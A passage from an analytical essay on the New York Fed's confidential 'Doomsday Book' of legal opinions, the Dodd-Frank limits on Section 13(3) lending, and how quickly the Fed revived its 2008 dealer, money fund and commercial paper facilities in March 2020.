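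By then the page did not include a ready-made contract, because the lawyers had removed their template for lending to a non-bank through a bank from the 2004 edition. They thought the easier voting rule of 2001 had made it unnecessary. The template also had a flaw. The loan was without recourse, so the bank was supposed to default and hand over the collateral if it lost value, but defaulting on one loan can put a bank in default on its other debts. The editors noted that a put option might fix this by letting the bank sell the collateral to the Fed in exchange for cancelling the debt.

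In March 2008 the New York Fed gave JPMorgan such an option. Its lawyers still had their old memoranda on lending through a bank and an unfinished draft of a general non-recourse agreement. One paragraph of the contract they signed mistakenly referred to JPMorgan as "Bank", the contract's term for the New York Fed. They later corrected the filed copy for "the convenience of future users".

The book seems to have given the lawyers a structure, an argument that the structure was legal and a warning about where it might fail, but they still had to write the contract.

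### How the book became public

The public learned of the Doomsday Book in 2014. Kuvvet traces this to a trial that year, in which former shareholders of the insurer AIG challenged the terms of the government's 2008 rescue. They argued that the Fed had ignored legal opinions in the book when it took a 79.9 percent stake in the company. *The New York Federal Reserve's "Doomsday Book" Has Been (Partially) Revealed* (Notes on the Crises, 2024) instead credits Geithner's memoir, also published in 2014. At the trial, Geithner testified that he and his colleagues had occasionally consulted the book during the crisis. The New York Fed's lawyer told the court that the book was the only one of tens of thousands of documents that the bank had tried to keep confidential.

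Kuvvet requested the book in May 2022. The New York Fed sent him 122 pages from the 2006 and 2012 editions, with names blacked out, and said it was withholding other relevant documents. The pages list the agreements and opinions and comment on many of them, but do not include the opinions themselves. The newsletter Notes on the Crises then filed more than 120 requests for related documents. Most failed because the documents belonged to the New York Fed, which is not a federal agency under the freedom of information law. The Board withheld other documents, including a 1975 memo on emergency lending, citing attorney-client privilege.

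### What Congress changed in 2010

Before Dodd-Frank, the Fed could use Section 13(3) to lend to any individual, partnership or corporation. Dodd-Frank amended the section to allow lending only through a programme or facility with "broad-based eligibility". A programme does not qualify if its purpose is to save one particular company from bankruptcy, or if the Fed designed it to take assets off one company's books.

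Congress added other conditions:

- The Fed may not lend to an insolvent borrower.
- The security for the loans has to be sufficient to protect taxpayers from losses.
- The Treasury secretary has to approve a programme before the Board establishes it.
- The Board has to report to two congressional committees within seven days of authorising assistance, and then every 30 days while any is outstanding.

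In 2015 the Board revised Regulation A to make some of this more precise. At least five borrowers must be eligible for a programme. A firm counts as insolvent if it is in bankruptcy, or if it has generally not paid its undisputed debts during the previous 90 days. The interest rate must be above the market rate in normal times, so that borrowers stop using the programme as conditions recover. New lending must stop after a year unless the Board renews the programme.

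These changes made some of the old legal advice useless. In 2006 the New York Fed's lawyers thought the Board could secretly authorise a Reserve Bank to lend under Section 13(3) whenever the Reserve Bank chose. That would be very hard to reconcile with the requirements for prior Treasury approval and a report to Congress within a week. The lawyers also advised that the Board could waive the extra conditions for emergency lending in the old Regulation A, because the regulation bound only the Reserve Banks. The Board cannot waive conditions that Congress has put into the law.

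Some members of Congress thought Dodd-Frank still left the Fed too much freedom. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve* (2020) describes two bills that passed the House and would have limited Section 13(3) further. Janet Yellen, then the Fed's chair, objected that such limits would essentially repeal the Fed's remaining ability to act in a crisis. Her successor, Jerome Powell, also opposed tighter limits. Neither bill became law, so Dodd-Frank's 2010 terms still applied in March 2020.

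Dodd-Frank also made it easier to justify what were in effect asset purchases under Section 13(3). In 2008 the Fed's lawyers had agreed that the section allowed them, but not entirely on why. The Board's lawyers treated a purchase as a form of "discounting", the word in the statute, while the New York Fed's lawyers relied more on a power to lend without recourse. The 2012 edition of the Doomsday Book treats the question as largely settled, because Congress had amended Section 13(3) knowing how the Fed had used it and had not ruled those uses out.

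This was a convenient conclusion for the New York Fed, and Kuvvet criticises its habit of justifying powers by past practice rather than explicit permission from Congress. But the 2008 facilities were well known by 2010, and Congress chose to restrict who could use such programmes rather than forbid them. If that reading is right, the old legal argument did not have to be settled again in 2020.

### The 2008 programmes under the new rules

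| 2008 programme | Who it helped | Main difficulty under the new rules | Could the Fed reuse it in 2020? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial paper facility | Companies and other issuers with top-rated paper | Much of the paper was unsecured | Yes |
| Dealer facility | All primary dealers | None of substance | Yes |
| Money fund facility | Banks buying from money market funds | Showing that the banks lacked adequate credit | Yes |
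| Loan and asset purchase for Bear Stearns | One investment bank | It helped a single company | Not under Section 13(3) |
| Loan to AIG | One insurer | It helped a single company | Not under Section 13(3) |

The commercial paper facility easily meets the requirement of broad eligibility, since dozens of issuers registered within a week in 2008. The requirement that loans be secured was harder to meet. According to the 2012 edition, the Board's lawyers believed in 2008 that the surcharge on unsecured paper was necessary to satisfy Section 13(3), while the New York Fed's lawyers took no position. The surcharge was gone in 2020, and the Treasury's protection probably served the same legal purpose.

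The dealer facility needed the least legal adjustment because it was open to every primary dealer and lent against collateral. Some of the lending that the Fed added around it in 2008 would be more legally doubtful now. Kuvvet lists authorisations for the British securities subsidiaries of Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs and Merrill Lynch, and later for Citigroup's. Adding named firms looks much less like a broad-based programme.

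For the money fund facility, the awkward condition is the one requiring evidence that borrowers lacked adequate credit, because the borrowers were banks, which could use the discount window. Ordinary credit was probably not adequate for this purpose, since in March 2020 a bank could hardly have found a private lender willing to lend the full price of a fund's commercial paper without recourse.

The rescues of Bear Stearns and AIG would not have qualified under the amended clause, even on better terms. After the weekend loan, the New York Fed funded most of the purchase of Bear Stearns assets through a company called Maiden Lane, as part of JPMorgan's takeover of the firm. This took assets off the books of a particular company, which the clause expressly excludes. A loan to AIG would not have been broad-based even if the Fed had charged more or taken better collateral.

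The Fed may still have a way around this. The broad-based rule does not apply to ordinary discount window loans to banks, which rest on a different clause, Section 10B. In 2012 the New York Fed's lawyers still considered a 1997 memorandum "particularly useful" for its argument that a Reserve Bank could make such loans without recourse. In theory the Fed could again lend to a bank that then lent to a failing firm, as it did for Bear Stearns. But this is far from settled. The 2006 edition mentions a Board general counsel's informal opinion that Reserve Banks had no power to make non-recourse loans at all, and Dodd-Frank made it harder for a bank to pass such money to its own affiliates.

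### Ten billion dollars for each of two facilities

The Treasury provided $10 billion of protection for each of the two facilities, one for commercial paper and one for money funds. The money came from the Exchange Stabilization Fund, which the Treasury already controlled (Labonte, *The Federal Reserve's Response to COVID-19*, 2020). The facilities could therefore go ahead before Congress passed the CARES Act, the relief law of 27 March that paid for much larger programmes. They accounted for less than a tenth of the $215 billion that the Treasury had pledged to Fed facilities by June.

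In the commercial paper facility, the Treasury invested its money in the special purpose vehicle. If issuers defaulted, the Treasury would lose its investment before the New York Fed lost any of its loan. For the money fund facility, the Treasury gave a guarantee instead and moved $1.5 billion of the $10 billion into an account at the Fed. Held could not explain why the Treasury chose a guarantee, but the reason seems to be that this facility had no vehicle to invest in. The 2008 money fund facility had no Treasury protection.

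The size of the commercial paper protection makes sense when set beside the 2008 figures. Applying the highest of the 2008 estimates of stressed losses to the first vehicle's peak holdings gives

$350 billion × 1.38% = $4.8 billion.

The Treasury's $10 billion would have covered about twice that. The comparison is rough because the issuers and the source of the stress differed in 2020, but it suggests that the Fed could have bought as much paper as in 2008 without using all of the $10 billion.

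For programmes funded by the CARES Act, the Fed could lend a set multiple of the Treasury's contribution, such as ten to one. It set no multiple for these two facilities. Held agreed with his interviewer that the Treasury's money was there mainly because the facilities were taking on unsecured debt. He added that a ratio "might imply there's a limit", which would have weakened the message to markets. The Fed also wanted to avoid unnecessary differences from 2008, because people would ask why it had made each one.

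The dealer facility received no Treasury money, but there the Fed already had the collateral and a claim on the dealer's other assets.

### Bank capital relief

The money fund facility also needed a change to bank capital rules, which are separate from Section 13(3). These rules require banks to hold enough capital relative to their assets, and buying assets with borrowed money lowers that ratio. For example, a bank with $80 billion of capital and $1,000 billion of assets has a ratio of 8 percent. If it borrows $50 billion from the Boston Fed to buy commercial paper from money market funds, the ratio drops to about 7.6 percent.

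The bank in this example has hardly become riskier, because the Boston Fed bears the loss if the paper defaults. But under the normal rules, its capital ratio would still drop, and a bank close to its limit might refuse to take part. On 19 March, the day after the Fed announced the facility, the three federal banking regulators issued an interim rule to prevent this. Labonte writes that under the rule, these loans would not affect a bank's compliance with its capital requirements.

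Kuvvet notes that the Board authorised the 2008 version together with an exemption from Section 23A, which restricts a bank's dealings with its affiliates. Without the exemption, a bank could have had trouble buying paper from a fund in the same group. A lawyer reusing only the loan agreement and the Section 13(3) resolution could easily overlook permissions like this.

### Did Treasury approval slow anything down?

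When Congress made Treasury approval compulsory, some people worried that it would politicise emergency lending. Held told the Yale Program on Financial Stability that "none of that occurred" in 2020. Fed and Treasury officials talked every day, and Powell and the Treasury secretary went through the term sheets in detail themselves. Held thought the new requirement largely codified what the two institutions had already done in 2008. He found the Treasury's involvement helpful, particularly once the CARES Act was funding some of the programmes.

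Held was talking mostly about political interference rather than delays, and he said he was a step removed from many of the conversations between Powell and the secretary. He was also one of the people responsible for the response, so he had some reason to remember it favorably.

The dates support him, though. The Fed published three lists of assets for the money fund facility in five days. As Held understood it, any material change required a new vote, and Fed staff consulted the Treasury about changes to collateral even when no vote was required. The two institutions must therefore have dealt with the terms each time. If approval added a delay, it was probably only hours.

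Treasury approval was easy to get in March 2020 because the Fed and the Treasury both wanted the facilities open as soon as possible. But Dodd-Frank lets the Treasury secretary veto such facilities, so an administration that disagreed with the Fed about the emergency could block them.

### Legal structures and legal opinions

The published terms of the old and new facilities match closely, which shows that the Fed reused its legal structures. Held said that when the Fed revived its older facilities, it deliberately kept to what had worked before, including using a vehicle for commercial paper.

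There is much less evidence about the opinions. The 2012 edition shows that the New York Fed had filed them where its lawyers could find them. It lists folders of documents for the commercial paper and dealer facilities, and a Board staff opinion on the authority for the dealer facility. That opinion is dated 2 April 2008, more than two weeks after the Board authorised the facility. The lawyers may well have settled the question before they wrote the opinion, but their successors in 2020 could start with the written version.

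The New York Fed's collection had no documents for the money fund facility, because the Boston Fed had prepared them. The 2012 edition came out three years before the Board revised Regulation A, and no later edition is public.

No public document shows a lawyer consulting any of these opinions in March 2020. The closest evidence is a statement by Boyarchenko and colleagues that the revived commercial paper facility drew on the original's legal "blueprints", which could mean opinions, contracts or both. Held never mentions the Doomsday Book in his interview, and the playbooks he describes taking off the shelf are plans from earlier epidemics for keeping staff safe.

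The lawyers may not have needed the old opinions much. By 2012 the New York Fed regarded most of its earlier opinions on emergency lending as only of historical interest, since Dodd-Frank and the events of 2008 had overtaken them. For example, the opinion that Section 13(3) allowed loans to cities addressed whether a city counted among the individuals, partnerships and corporations that could borrow. Congress had removed those words by the time the opinion would have been useful, on 23 March 2020, when the Fed made municipal paper eligible for the commercial paper facility.

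Some of the legal experience was also available outside the Fed's files. Brookings (2018) released a draft chapter on the legal side of the 2008 response, including the Fed's broad-based lending programmes and the obstacles officials had met. The Fed's lawyers in 2020 could have worked from the confidential opinions, from the amended law and the published terms, or from their own memories of 2008. Held had worked on the legal response to both crises.

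## What did experienced staff add that documents could not?

Held and several others worked on both crises, but Daleep Singh, the head of the New York Fed's Markets Group, which carries out the Fed's market operations, did not. He was a trader during the 2008 crisis and took the Markets Group job in February 2020, after about two years at a Brazilian asset manager. By his account, his staff were still working out how to reopen the old facilities before his first month ended. So the Fed's institutional memory did not depend on the head of markets having run a facility before. It could have come from the files, from colleagues such as Logan, or from both. Because the Fed had both in March 2020, it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

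### Preparation from late February

Singh told the Yale Program on Financial Stability in November 2022 that on his first day, market contacts emailed him congratulations and pictures of empty streets in Shanghai. By the end of February, US markets were under strain, and he says he began to think seriously about whether the New York Fed could run its 2008 facilities again. He and his colleagues told their teams to think about how to restart the dealer and commercial paper facilities. They also considered the Term Auction Facility (TAF), through which the Fed had auctioned loans to banks from late 2007.

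Singh also called Justin Muzinich, the deputy Treasury secretary, and asked whether he was familiar with the TALF, a programme from the earlier crisis that lent to investors in securities backed by consumer and business loans. Singh thought it was the most relevant of the old programmes because it could support small businesses.

If Singh has the dates right, this work began between two and a half and three weeks before the announcements of 17 March. The Fed's records neither confirm this nor rule it out. Singh joined the Committee's call on 2 March, but the transcript doesn't mention reviving the 2008 lending facilities. Kashkari asked for work on what the Fed could do if its policy rate was near zero and companies still faced high borrowing costs, and Mester and Daly also wanted staff to plan the next steps. Nobody on the call told them that the New York Fed was already looking at its old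 facilities. However, the call was short and mainly about an interest rate cut, so the omission is only weak evidence against Singh's dates.

On 15 March Robert Kaplan, president of the Dallas Fed, asked how far staff had got with the commercial paper programme. According to the Federal Reserve's transcript, Lehnert replied that Board and New York Fed staff had been working on it jointly and had identified a set of policy questions for the Board. Powell added that trying to "slam them together" for that day had not worked, referring to the commercial paper programme and the TAF.

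Held remembers the pace differently. He told the Yale Program on Financial Stability that "we went from zero to 100 over a weekend". The lawyers may have joined in later than the markets staff, or the February instruction may have produced little more than a list of options. Either way, the Fed had to choose its terms in mid-March. Lehnert's answer suggests that the remaining work was making these choices, not searching for old documents.

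Singh's memory is good on some points and poor on others. He recalls that Powell came back shaken from a G20 meeting in Saudi Arabia, and on the 2 March call Powell did describe growing concern there about the virus. But Singh says the Boston Fed's facilities opened a little after New York's, when Boston's money fund facility opened three weeks before New York's commercial paper facility. When the interviewer asked which Treasury money had backed which facility, Singh said he was "going fuzzy".

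Singh had no transcripts to check his memory against. The Fed releases them after about five years, and those for 2020 came out only in January 2026, as Axios' *New 2020 transcripts show Fed's pandemic response* (2026) reported. He was also describing a response he had helped lead and most people considered a success. His account of late February is plausible, but no public document from the time supports it.

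### Who had stayed and who had left

None of the three people who led the Markets Group between 2007 and 2019 still worked at the Fed in March 2020. William Dudley, the first of them, was later president of the New York Fed until 2018, according to the Yale Program on Financial Stability. There was more continuity among the staff below them.

| | During the 2008 crisis and its aftermath | In March 2020 |
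|---|---|---|
| Lorie Logan | New York Fed markets staff | Manager of the Fed's market operations |
| Michael Held | New York Fed, legal and governance work | General counsel of the New York Fed |
| Andreas Lehnert | Board staff | Director of the Board's financial stability division |
| Eric Rosengren | Boston Fed | President of the Boston Fed |
| Neel Kashkari | Treasury | President of the Minneapolis Fed |
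| William Dudley | Head of the Markets Group, 2007 to 2009 | Left in 2018 |
| Brian Sack | Head of the Markets Group, 2009 to 2012 | Had left |
| Simon Potter | New York Fed research staff, later head of the Markets Group | Left in 2019 |
| Thomas Baxter | General counsel of the New York Fed | Had retired |
| Donald Kohn | Vice chair of the Board | Left in 2010 |
| Daleep Singh | Trader | Head of the Markets Group |

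The continuity helped with at least one of the revived facilities. Rosengren had dealt with the money funds' troubles in 2008, and his bank ran the lending facility for those funds in both crises.

Singh's case is a weaker test of institutional memory than it first appears, because he had Logan working beside him and already knew the 2008 facilities by name. He had joined the Treasury in 2011 and later ran its financial markets office. His case suggests that the head of markets doesn't need to have run an emergency facility before, but it doesn't show whether a whole team of newcomers could have reopened one from the files.

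None of the former officials says how many of the traders, lawyers and accountants who ran the 2008 facilities were still there in 2020. But Singh says he preferred not to rely only on people who had worked on the facilities in 2008 and 2009, which implies that enough of them remained to form the obvious team.

### What the files could teach

After the 2008 crisis, Jamie McAndrews, who led research at the New York Fed together with Potter, organised a series of papers on the facilities. Staff from research, markets and bank supervision described how each facility worked and the thinking behind it. Potter, who left the New York Fed in 2019, told the Yale Program on Financial Stability that he went back to these papers in March and April 2020 to understand what the Fed was going to do.

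This is probably the best evidence that written records could supply much of the knowledge needed. Potter had not helped to design the 2008 commercial paper facility, although he was at the New York Fed at the time. But seven years running the Markets Group had prepared him unusually well to understand the records, and someone without that background would presumably have learned less from them.

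Logan had also co-written a chapter on the 2008 emergency lending programmes with Patrick Parkinson and William Nelson, two other Fed veterans. It circulated in draft in 2018. When the Fed needed those programmes again in March 2020, she was managing its market operations. Her recommendations that month can't be clearly divided into what she remembered and what she had already written down.

### What staff had learned by doing

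Some tasks are much easier for people who have done them before. When Sack took over the Markets Group in 2009, the Fed had recently begun buying large amounts of mortgage-backed securities. It had no system of its own for buying them, so it temporarily hired outside managers. Sack told the Yale Program on Financial Stability that carrying out the purchases involved hundreds of decisions on matters such as accounting, technology and contracts. By 15 March 2020 this work was familiar, and Logan could tell the Committee that her staff planned to buy about $80 billion of these securities in the first month.

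Practice did not always prevent mistakes. Potter said that New York Fed staff had rehearsed repo lending while he was there, but something still went wrong when they tried to run an operation on 17 September 2019. The Fed then lent through repo on a large scale in the months before the pandemic. In *Liquidity Shocks*, a speech on the lessons of the two crises, Logan (2021) said the Fed was fortunate to have those operations in place when the pandemic hit. Nobody had a comparable chance to practise buying commercial paper, because the New York Fed had dissolved the vehicle for it in 2010.

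Knowing why an old tool had worked could also be a reason not to use it. Kashkari asked on 15 March why the TAF was not among the proposals. The Fed had designed its auctions to overcome banks' fear that borrowing at the discount window would make them look weak. Thomas Laubach, a Board economist, gave several reasons to wait:

- The Fed was about to make discount window loans cheaper, relative to its policy rate, than they had been when it created the TAF in 2007.
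- Foreign banks had been the main users of the auctions, and the Fed was already offering dollars through foreign central banks.
- The Fed now had to disclose the borrowers in either case, so the auctions no longer had an advantage in secrecy.

Kashkari, who had been at the Treasury in 2008, said he had been hoping for better arguments and thought the Fed should do both. Williams said the auctions would not be hard to start, so the disagreement was about whether they were needed. The Fed never restarted them, and Singh recalled that banks borrowed enough from the discount window to make them unnecessary. Experience of 2008 clearly did not settle the question, since Kashkari drew the opposite lesson from it. A written note could have contained all of Laubach's reasons, but somebody had to connect what had happened in 2007 with what had changed since, within days.

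Sometimes staff saw a problem with the old design and the Fed copied it anyway. Two days after Lehnert's warning about lower-rated commercial paper, the Fed announced a facility that still excluded most of it. Staff remembered the old limit and knew it no longer suited the market, but that was not enough to change it. The Fed may have worried about losses or about the time a new design would take. Held's account of why the Fed avoided departures from 2008 would also fit.

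### Whom to call

Singh had been talking to some of his contacts for almost 20 years. They worked at pension funds, insurers, hedge funds and other firms, many of which did not deal directly with the New York Fed. He knew how they usually talked about markets, so he took it seriously when they all became alarmed at once. A successor could inherit his phone list but would need years to learn how each person normally talked.

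The exchange between Kaplan and Lehnert shows what such contacts could add. Lehnert said on 15 March that a run on money funds like the one in 2008 was not necessarily part of the problem, or not yet. Kaplan replied that his contacts feared a run and expected it that week. The run had begun more than a week earlier. The Fed already had information about it, because Logan had told the same meeting that some money funds facing withdrawals were selling commercial paper. But Lehnert, who knew the 2008 episode well, was still not treating it as a run. The Fed announced the money fund facility three days after the meeting.

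Singh does not name that facility among those his teams considered in February, although he mentions "other liquidity facilities" without listing them all. The early preparation may have concentrated on the facilities New York had run and left out Boston's.

Knowing whom to ask inside the Fed mattered too. Kohn, who spent 40 years there, told the Yale Program on Financial Stability that he could help in 2008 because he knew the history and "who could do what". A new vice chair can't learn from an organisation chart which economist has already worked on a similar problem.

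Staff could use the files to answer simpler questions, such as which firms to rehire for the commercial paper vehicle. But the New York Fed had little experience with city and state debt, so it hired one law firm that knew the lenders' side of that market and another that knew the borrowers' side. The Board also brought in Kent Hiteshew, a specialist in the market, to work on the new facility full-time.

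### Sending everyone home

The Fed also had to keep its own staff working. Held said the New York Fed had plans from SARS, the respiratory disease that spread in 2003, and from other, more local outbreaks. In January and February 2020, its managers first considered restricting trips to Asia and requiring staff to report visits to affected places. Then they had to work out whom to send home and for how long, whether everyone had a laptop, and whether the network could carry enough video calls.

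The old plans did not cover an outbreak on this scale, and Held says the bank was less prepared than it would have liked. But managers had thought about most of these questions before the worst weeks in the markets. Held recalls that staff had been at home for about a week when conditions got much worse. Singh remembers being in the building almost around the clock with Williams, Logan and others. Both accounts are probably right, since the bank could send most people home while a small group stayed.

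Logan warned the Committee on 2 March that financial firms were activating emergency plans they had never tested on a large scale or for long. Her own staff soon faced the same problem. She said on 15 March that they would be running more operations than ever before, from several locations, and that technical problems might delay some. They had procedures for rescheduling any delayed operations.

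Experience of 2008 offered little help with working remotely. Staff slept in the office and in nearby hotels for weeks during that crisis, according to Potter, but in 2020 it was safer to keep people apart. Held says they at first used conference calls, out of "muscle memory", and learned to use video meetings while building the facilities.

### Training the next group

Singh wanted more people to know how to run an emergency facility at the end of the crisis than at the start. "We weren't trying to create a small group of crisis-fighting heroes," he said. He and his colleagues put newcomers alongside people who had worked on the 2008 programmes, moved staff between facilities and brought in people from other Reserve Banks. They documented their procedures as they went.

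The rotation also gave tired staff a rest, which was a good reason to do it even if nobody needed the facilities again. It made departures less damaging too. Singh, the New York Fed's head of markets, left in February 2021, and Held, its general counsel, left in June 2022.

In September 2008, Kohn saw what can happen without this kind of preparation. He was dismayed to find that AIG's executives could not say how much cash the company had from day to day or might soon need. One man had run AIG for decades before leaving, and Kohn thought its systems had not been built to survive a change of leader. The Fed's position in 2020 was much better, but comparing it with AIG makes it look especially good, since AIG was badly run and close to collapse.

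Organisations can also lose knowledge when nobody leaves. In the mid-1990s the New York Fed moved its research economists out of the markets and supervision departments and into a separate group. Potter thinks they lost some understanding of how financial institutions were changing as a result. Before the 2008 crisis, a colleague on the payments side had long been arguing with the researchers about how fragile tri-party repo was. He turned out to be right, but the bank had made little progress on the problem by the time the crisis came.

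The former officials disagree about how ready the Fed was in 2020. Sack, who had overseen seven of the old facilities, said that having a playbook allowed the Fed to act very quickly. He was partly praising his own work, and he watched the 2020 response from outside. Potter, also outside the Fed by then, was more critical, including of his own years in charge. He said his staff had done a lot of work on operational readiness but should have done more, such as practising with private firms.

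Potter's explanation is that when an operation fails, the blame falls on the people who run it rather than on those who decide whether they can rehearse it. Better records would not have fixed this, because someone senior still had to approve time for practice in years without a crisis.

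## How much faster was the 2020 response?

The dates only partly support Sack's view that a playbook let the Fed act very quickly. The Fed announced all three facilities within two days in 2020, compared with almost seven months in 2008. But all three took longer to open after they were announced than in 2008. Once their markets were in trouble, money market funds also waited longer for an announcement, while companies that sold commercial paper waited less.

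### From announcement to opening

The Federal Reserve (2008) announced the original dealer facility on a Sunday, the day it approved financing for JPMorgan's purchase of Bear Stearns, and opened it the next day. In September it announced the money fund facility on a Friday morning, and its *Policy Tools* page gives the following Monday as the facility's first day. It announced the commercial paper facility on 7 October (*Board announces creation of the Commercial Paper Funding Facility (CPFF)*, 2008) and a week later set 27 October as the first day of purchases (*Board announces additional details regarding the Commercial Paper Funding Facility (CPFF)*, 2008).

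The Federal Reserve announced the commercial paper facility on the morning of 17 March 2020 (Federal Reserve, 2020). It announced the dealer facility that evening and the money fund facility late the next night.

| Facility | Announced | Opened | Days | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dealers, 2008 | Sunday 16 March | Monday 17 March | 1 | 1 |
| Dealers, 2020 | Tuesday 17 March, 6 p.m. | Friday 20 March | 3 | 3 |
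| Money funds, 2008 | Friday 19 September, 8:30 a.m. | Monday 22 September | 3 | 1 |
| Money funds, 2020 | Wednesday 18 March, 11:30 p.m. | Monday 23 March | 5 | 3 |
| Commercial paper, 2008 | Tuesday 7 October, 9 a.m. | Monday 27 October | 20 | 13 |
| Commercial paper, 2020 | Tuesday 17 March, 10:45 a.m. | Tuesday 14 April | 28 | 20 |

The Board approved the money fund facility on 18 March 2020, according to the Federal Reserve's report to Congress. A summary box in the New York Fed's review gives the date as 20 March, but this seems to be a mistake.

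The last column leaves out weekends and Columbus Day 2008. On this count, the dealer and money fund facilities opened on the next working day in 2008 and on the third working day in 2020, so weekends do not explain why the revived facilities were slower.

Urgency partly explains the difference for dealers. In March 2008 the Fed wanted to start lending before the markets had a full day to react to the near-failure of Bear Stearns. No dealer was that close to collapse in March 2020. The 2008 facility was also simpler to explain because it made only overnight loans. The New York Fed's *Primary Dealer Credit Facility* (2008), a list of questions and answers for dealers, took effect on the Sunday of the announcement. In 2020 the equivalent document came out on 19 March, two days after the term sheet, according to Mayer Brown's *US Federal Reserve Reintroduces Primary Dealer Credit Facility in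 Crisis Effort* (2020), a law firm's note to clients.

The opening date is a poor guide to when help reached money funds. Banks could buy commercial paper from the funds right after the announcement and borrow against it later, but they could not pledge certificates of deposit until two days after the opening.

The commercial paper figures are harder to explain away. In 2008 the Fed had to create new legal, trading, investment, custodial and administrative infrastructure, according to Yale New Bagehot. In 2020 it had the blueprints for nearly all of this and could call on the same outside firms, but it still took eight days longer.

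Almost all of the extra time in 2020 came before registration opened. The New York Fed (2008) released the registration materials 13 days after the announcement, and issuers that wanted to sell on the first day had to register by day 16. Purchases began on day 20. The New York Fed (2020) opened registration on day 20, the deadline was day 23, and purchases began on day 28. Once registration opened, the first purchase took seven days in 2008 and eight in 2020.

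This is odd, because old forms, contracts and terms should help most in the period before registration. The Fed was also building several other facilities in 2020, which probably slowed this one. The Fed may also have felt less pressure to hurry. The 2008 vehicle bought more than $50 billion of paper on its first day, while the 2020 vehicle bought $4.3 billion in total.

### From stress to announcement

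New York Fed economists date the start of the 2008 run on money funds to 15 September, the day Lehman failed, and the start of the 2020 run to 6 March. The Fed announced a money fund facility four days into the 2008 run and 12 days into the 2020 run. By these dates, it took three times as long in 2020, even though it had the 2008 facility as a template.

How much faster the 2020 response was depends heavily on the starting date. Lehman's bankruptcy is the common starting point for 2008, but nothing comparable happened on 6 March 2020, when withdrawals began and then accelerated over several days. Friday 13 March, when the commercial paper market nearly stopped, is a reasonable alternative.

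| Days from the start of stress | 2008, from 15 September | 2020, from 6 March | 2020, from 13 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money fund facility announced | 4 | 12 | 5 |
| Money fund facility opened | 7 | 17 | 10 |
| Commercial paper facility announced | 22 | 11 | 4 |
| Commercial paper facility opened | 42 | 39 | 32 |

Counting from 13 March, the money fund announcement took almost the same time as in 2008. But that start date makes the Fed look faster, because it leaves out a week in which investors were already leaving the funds. A harsher count could start in late February, when Singh says his teams began thinking about the old facilities.

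The commercial paper announcement came sooner in 2020, whichever starting date is used. WilmerHale's *Federal Reserve Announces Commercial Paper Funding Facility* (2020), another law firm's note, published on the day of the announcement, described the Fed as acting at the "front end" of the turmoil, whereas in 2008 it had waited until several weeks after severe volatility began.

In 2008, the Fed spent some of those weeks finding out that support for the money funds would not bring buyers back. By 2020 its staff knew this could happen, so they could prepare both facilities at once. They saved time more because they knew how the previous crisis had unfolded than because they had old contracts on file.

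Companies that needed the Fed's cash, not just reassurance that it was coming, gained much less. They could first sell paper to the vehicle 42 days after the stress began in 2008 and 39 days after it began in 2020, a gain of three days. The gain is ten days if the 2020 count starts on 13 March.

Dealers are the hardest case, because there is no obvious starting date in either year. In 2008 the count could start with the weekend loan to Bear Stearns, two days before the facility was announced. It could also start three days earlier, on 11 March, when the Federal Reserve (2008) announced the Term Securities Lending Facility, which lent dealers Treasury securities against harder-to-sell collateral. In 2020 it could start on 9 or 12 March, when the Fed took steps to lend dealers more through repo, eight and five days before the facility. Depending on the dates chosen, the Fed took between the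 same time and four times as long in 2020 as in 2008.

All of these figures also leave out the Fed's other actions in the meantime, such as cutting interest rates and buying Treasuries in March 2020, so a slow announcement of one facility does not mean the Fed was idle.

### From the first announcement to the last

In 2008, the Fed announced its dealer, money market and commercial paper facilities over a span of 205 days. In 2020, it announced all three in just under 37 hours.

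Most of the 205 days reflect how the crisis unfolded rather than how fast the Fed could work. Money funds did not need a rescue until Lehman failed, six months after the trouble at Bear Stearns. Even with perfect plans for all three facilities, the Fed would have had no reason to open the other two in March 2008.

Leaving out the dealer facility makes the comparison fairer, since the Fed created the other two in response to the damage that followed Lehman's failure. It announced those two 18 days apart in 2008 and on consecutive days in 2020.

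This is probably the best evidence in the dates that reuse made the Fed faster. But the Fed spent some of the 18 days finding out whether support for the funds would be enough, and the pandemic strained all three markets within about a week. In 2020 the Fed had both a reason to act on everything at once and the plans to do it, and the dates can't show how much of the speed came from each.

The Richmond Fed quotes Kim Schoenholtz, an economist at New York University, as saying that the Fed took years to develop its crisis tools in 2007 to 2009 and revived them "almost instantaneously" in 2020. That is a fair description of how quickly the Fed announced the lending programs, but it took longer to open them, especially the one for commercial paper.

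The Fed also announced the facilities in a different order in 2020. The money fund facility came last, even though the run on the funds had been going on for 12 days. The Fed had a template for every facility, but it evidently did not announce them in the order in which markets broke down.

### Comparing facilities within 2020

Comparing 2008 with 2020 mixes the effect of the templates with the effect of the differences between the two crises. Another approach is to compare the 2020 facilities that had a predecessor with those that did not. The New York Fed's *Federal Reserve Special Facilities Initiated in Response to COVID-19* (2021) lists nine facilities under Section 13(3) and describes four as similar to facilities from the earlier crisis. These were the three for dealers, money funds and commercial paper, and the TALF, the programme Singh had asked Muzinich about.

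The Federal Reserve (2020) announced the TALF on 23 March, and investors could first apply for loans 86 days later, on 17 June. This was by far the longest wait for any revived facility, but it was a few weeks shorter than the first time. The Fed announced the original TALF in late November 2008 and took the first applications in mid-March 2009. Of the four revived facilities, only the TALF opened faster than its original.

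Two new facilities opened within about a week. One supported the Paycheck Protection Program, under which the government guaranteed loans to small businesses that kept paying their staff. The Fed lent to banks against these loans. The New Bagehot Project's case study says the Board authorised the facility on 8 April, announced it on the 9th and opened it on the 16th.

The other let foreign central banks raise dollars by selling Treasuries to the Fed and agreeing to buy them back. The Fed announced it on 31 March, according to Clarida and colleagues, and opened it on 6 April. It is not one of the nine because the Fed did not need Section 13(3) to create it.

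Two new facilities for corporate bonds were much slower to start. The Fed announced both on 23 March. One bought existing debt, starting with exchange-traded funds (funds that hold bonds and trade like shares) on 12 May and adding individual bonds on 16 June. The other was set up to buy new bonds directly from companies. It opened on 29 June, but no company ever used it.

| 2020 facility | Days to opening | Predecessor in the 2008 crisis? | Mainly used existing systems? |
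|---|---|---|---|
| Dealers | 3 | Yes | Yes, tri-party repo |
| Money funds | 5 | Yes | Yes, discount window paperwork |
| Foreign central banks | 6 | No | Yes, their accounts at the New York Fed |
| Paycheck Protection lending | 7 | No | Yes, Reserve Banks' lending to banks |
| Commercial paper | 28 | Yes | No |
| Existing corporate bonds | 50 for funds, 85 for bonds | No | No |
| TALF | 86 | Yes | No |
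| New corporate bonds | 98 | No | No |

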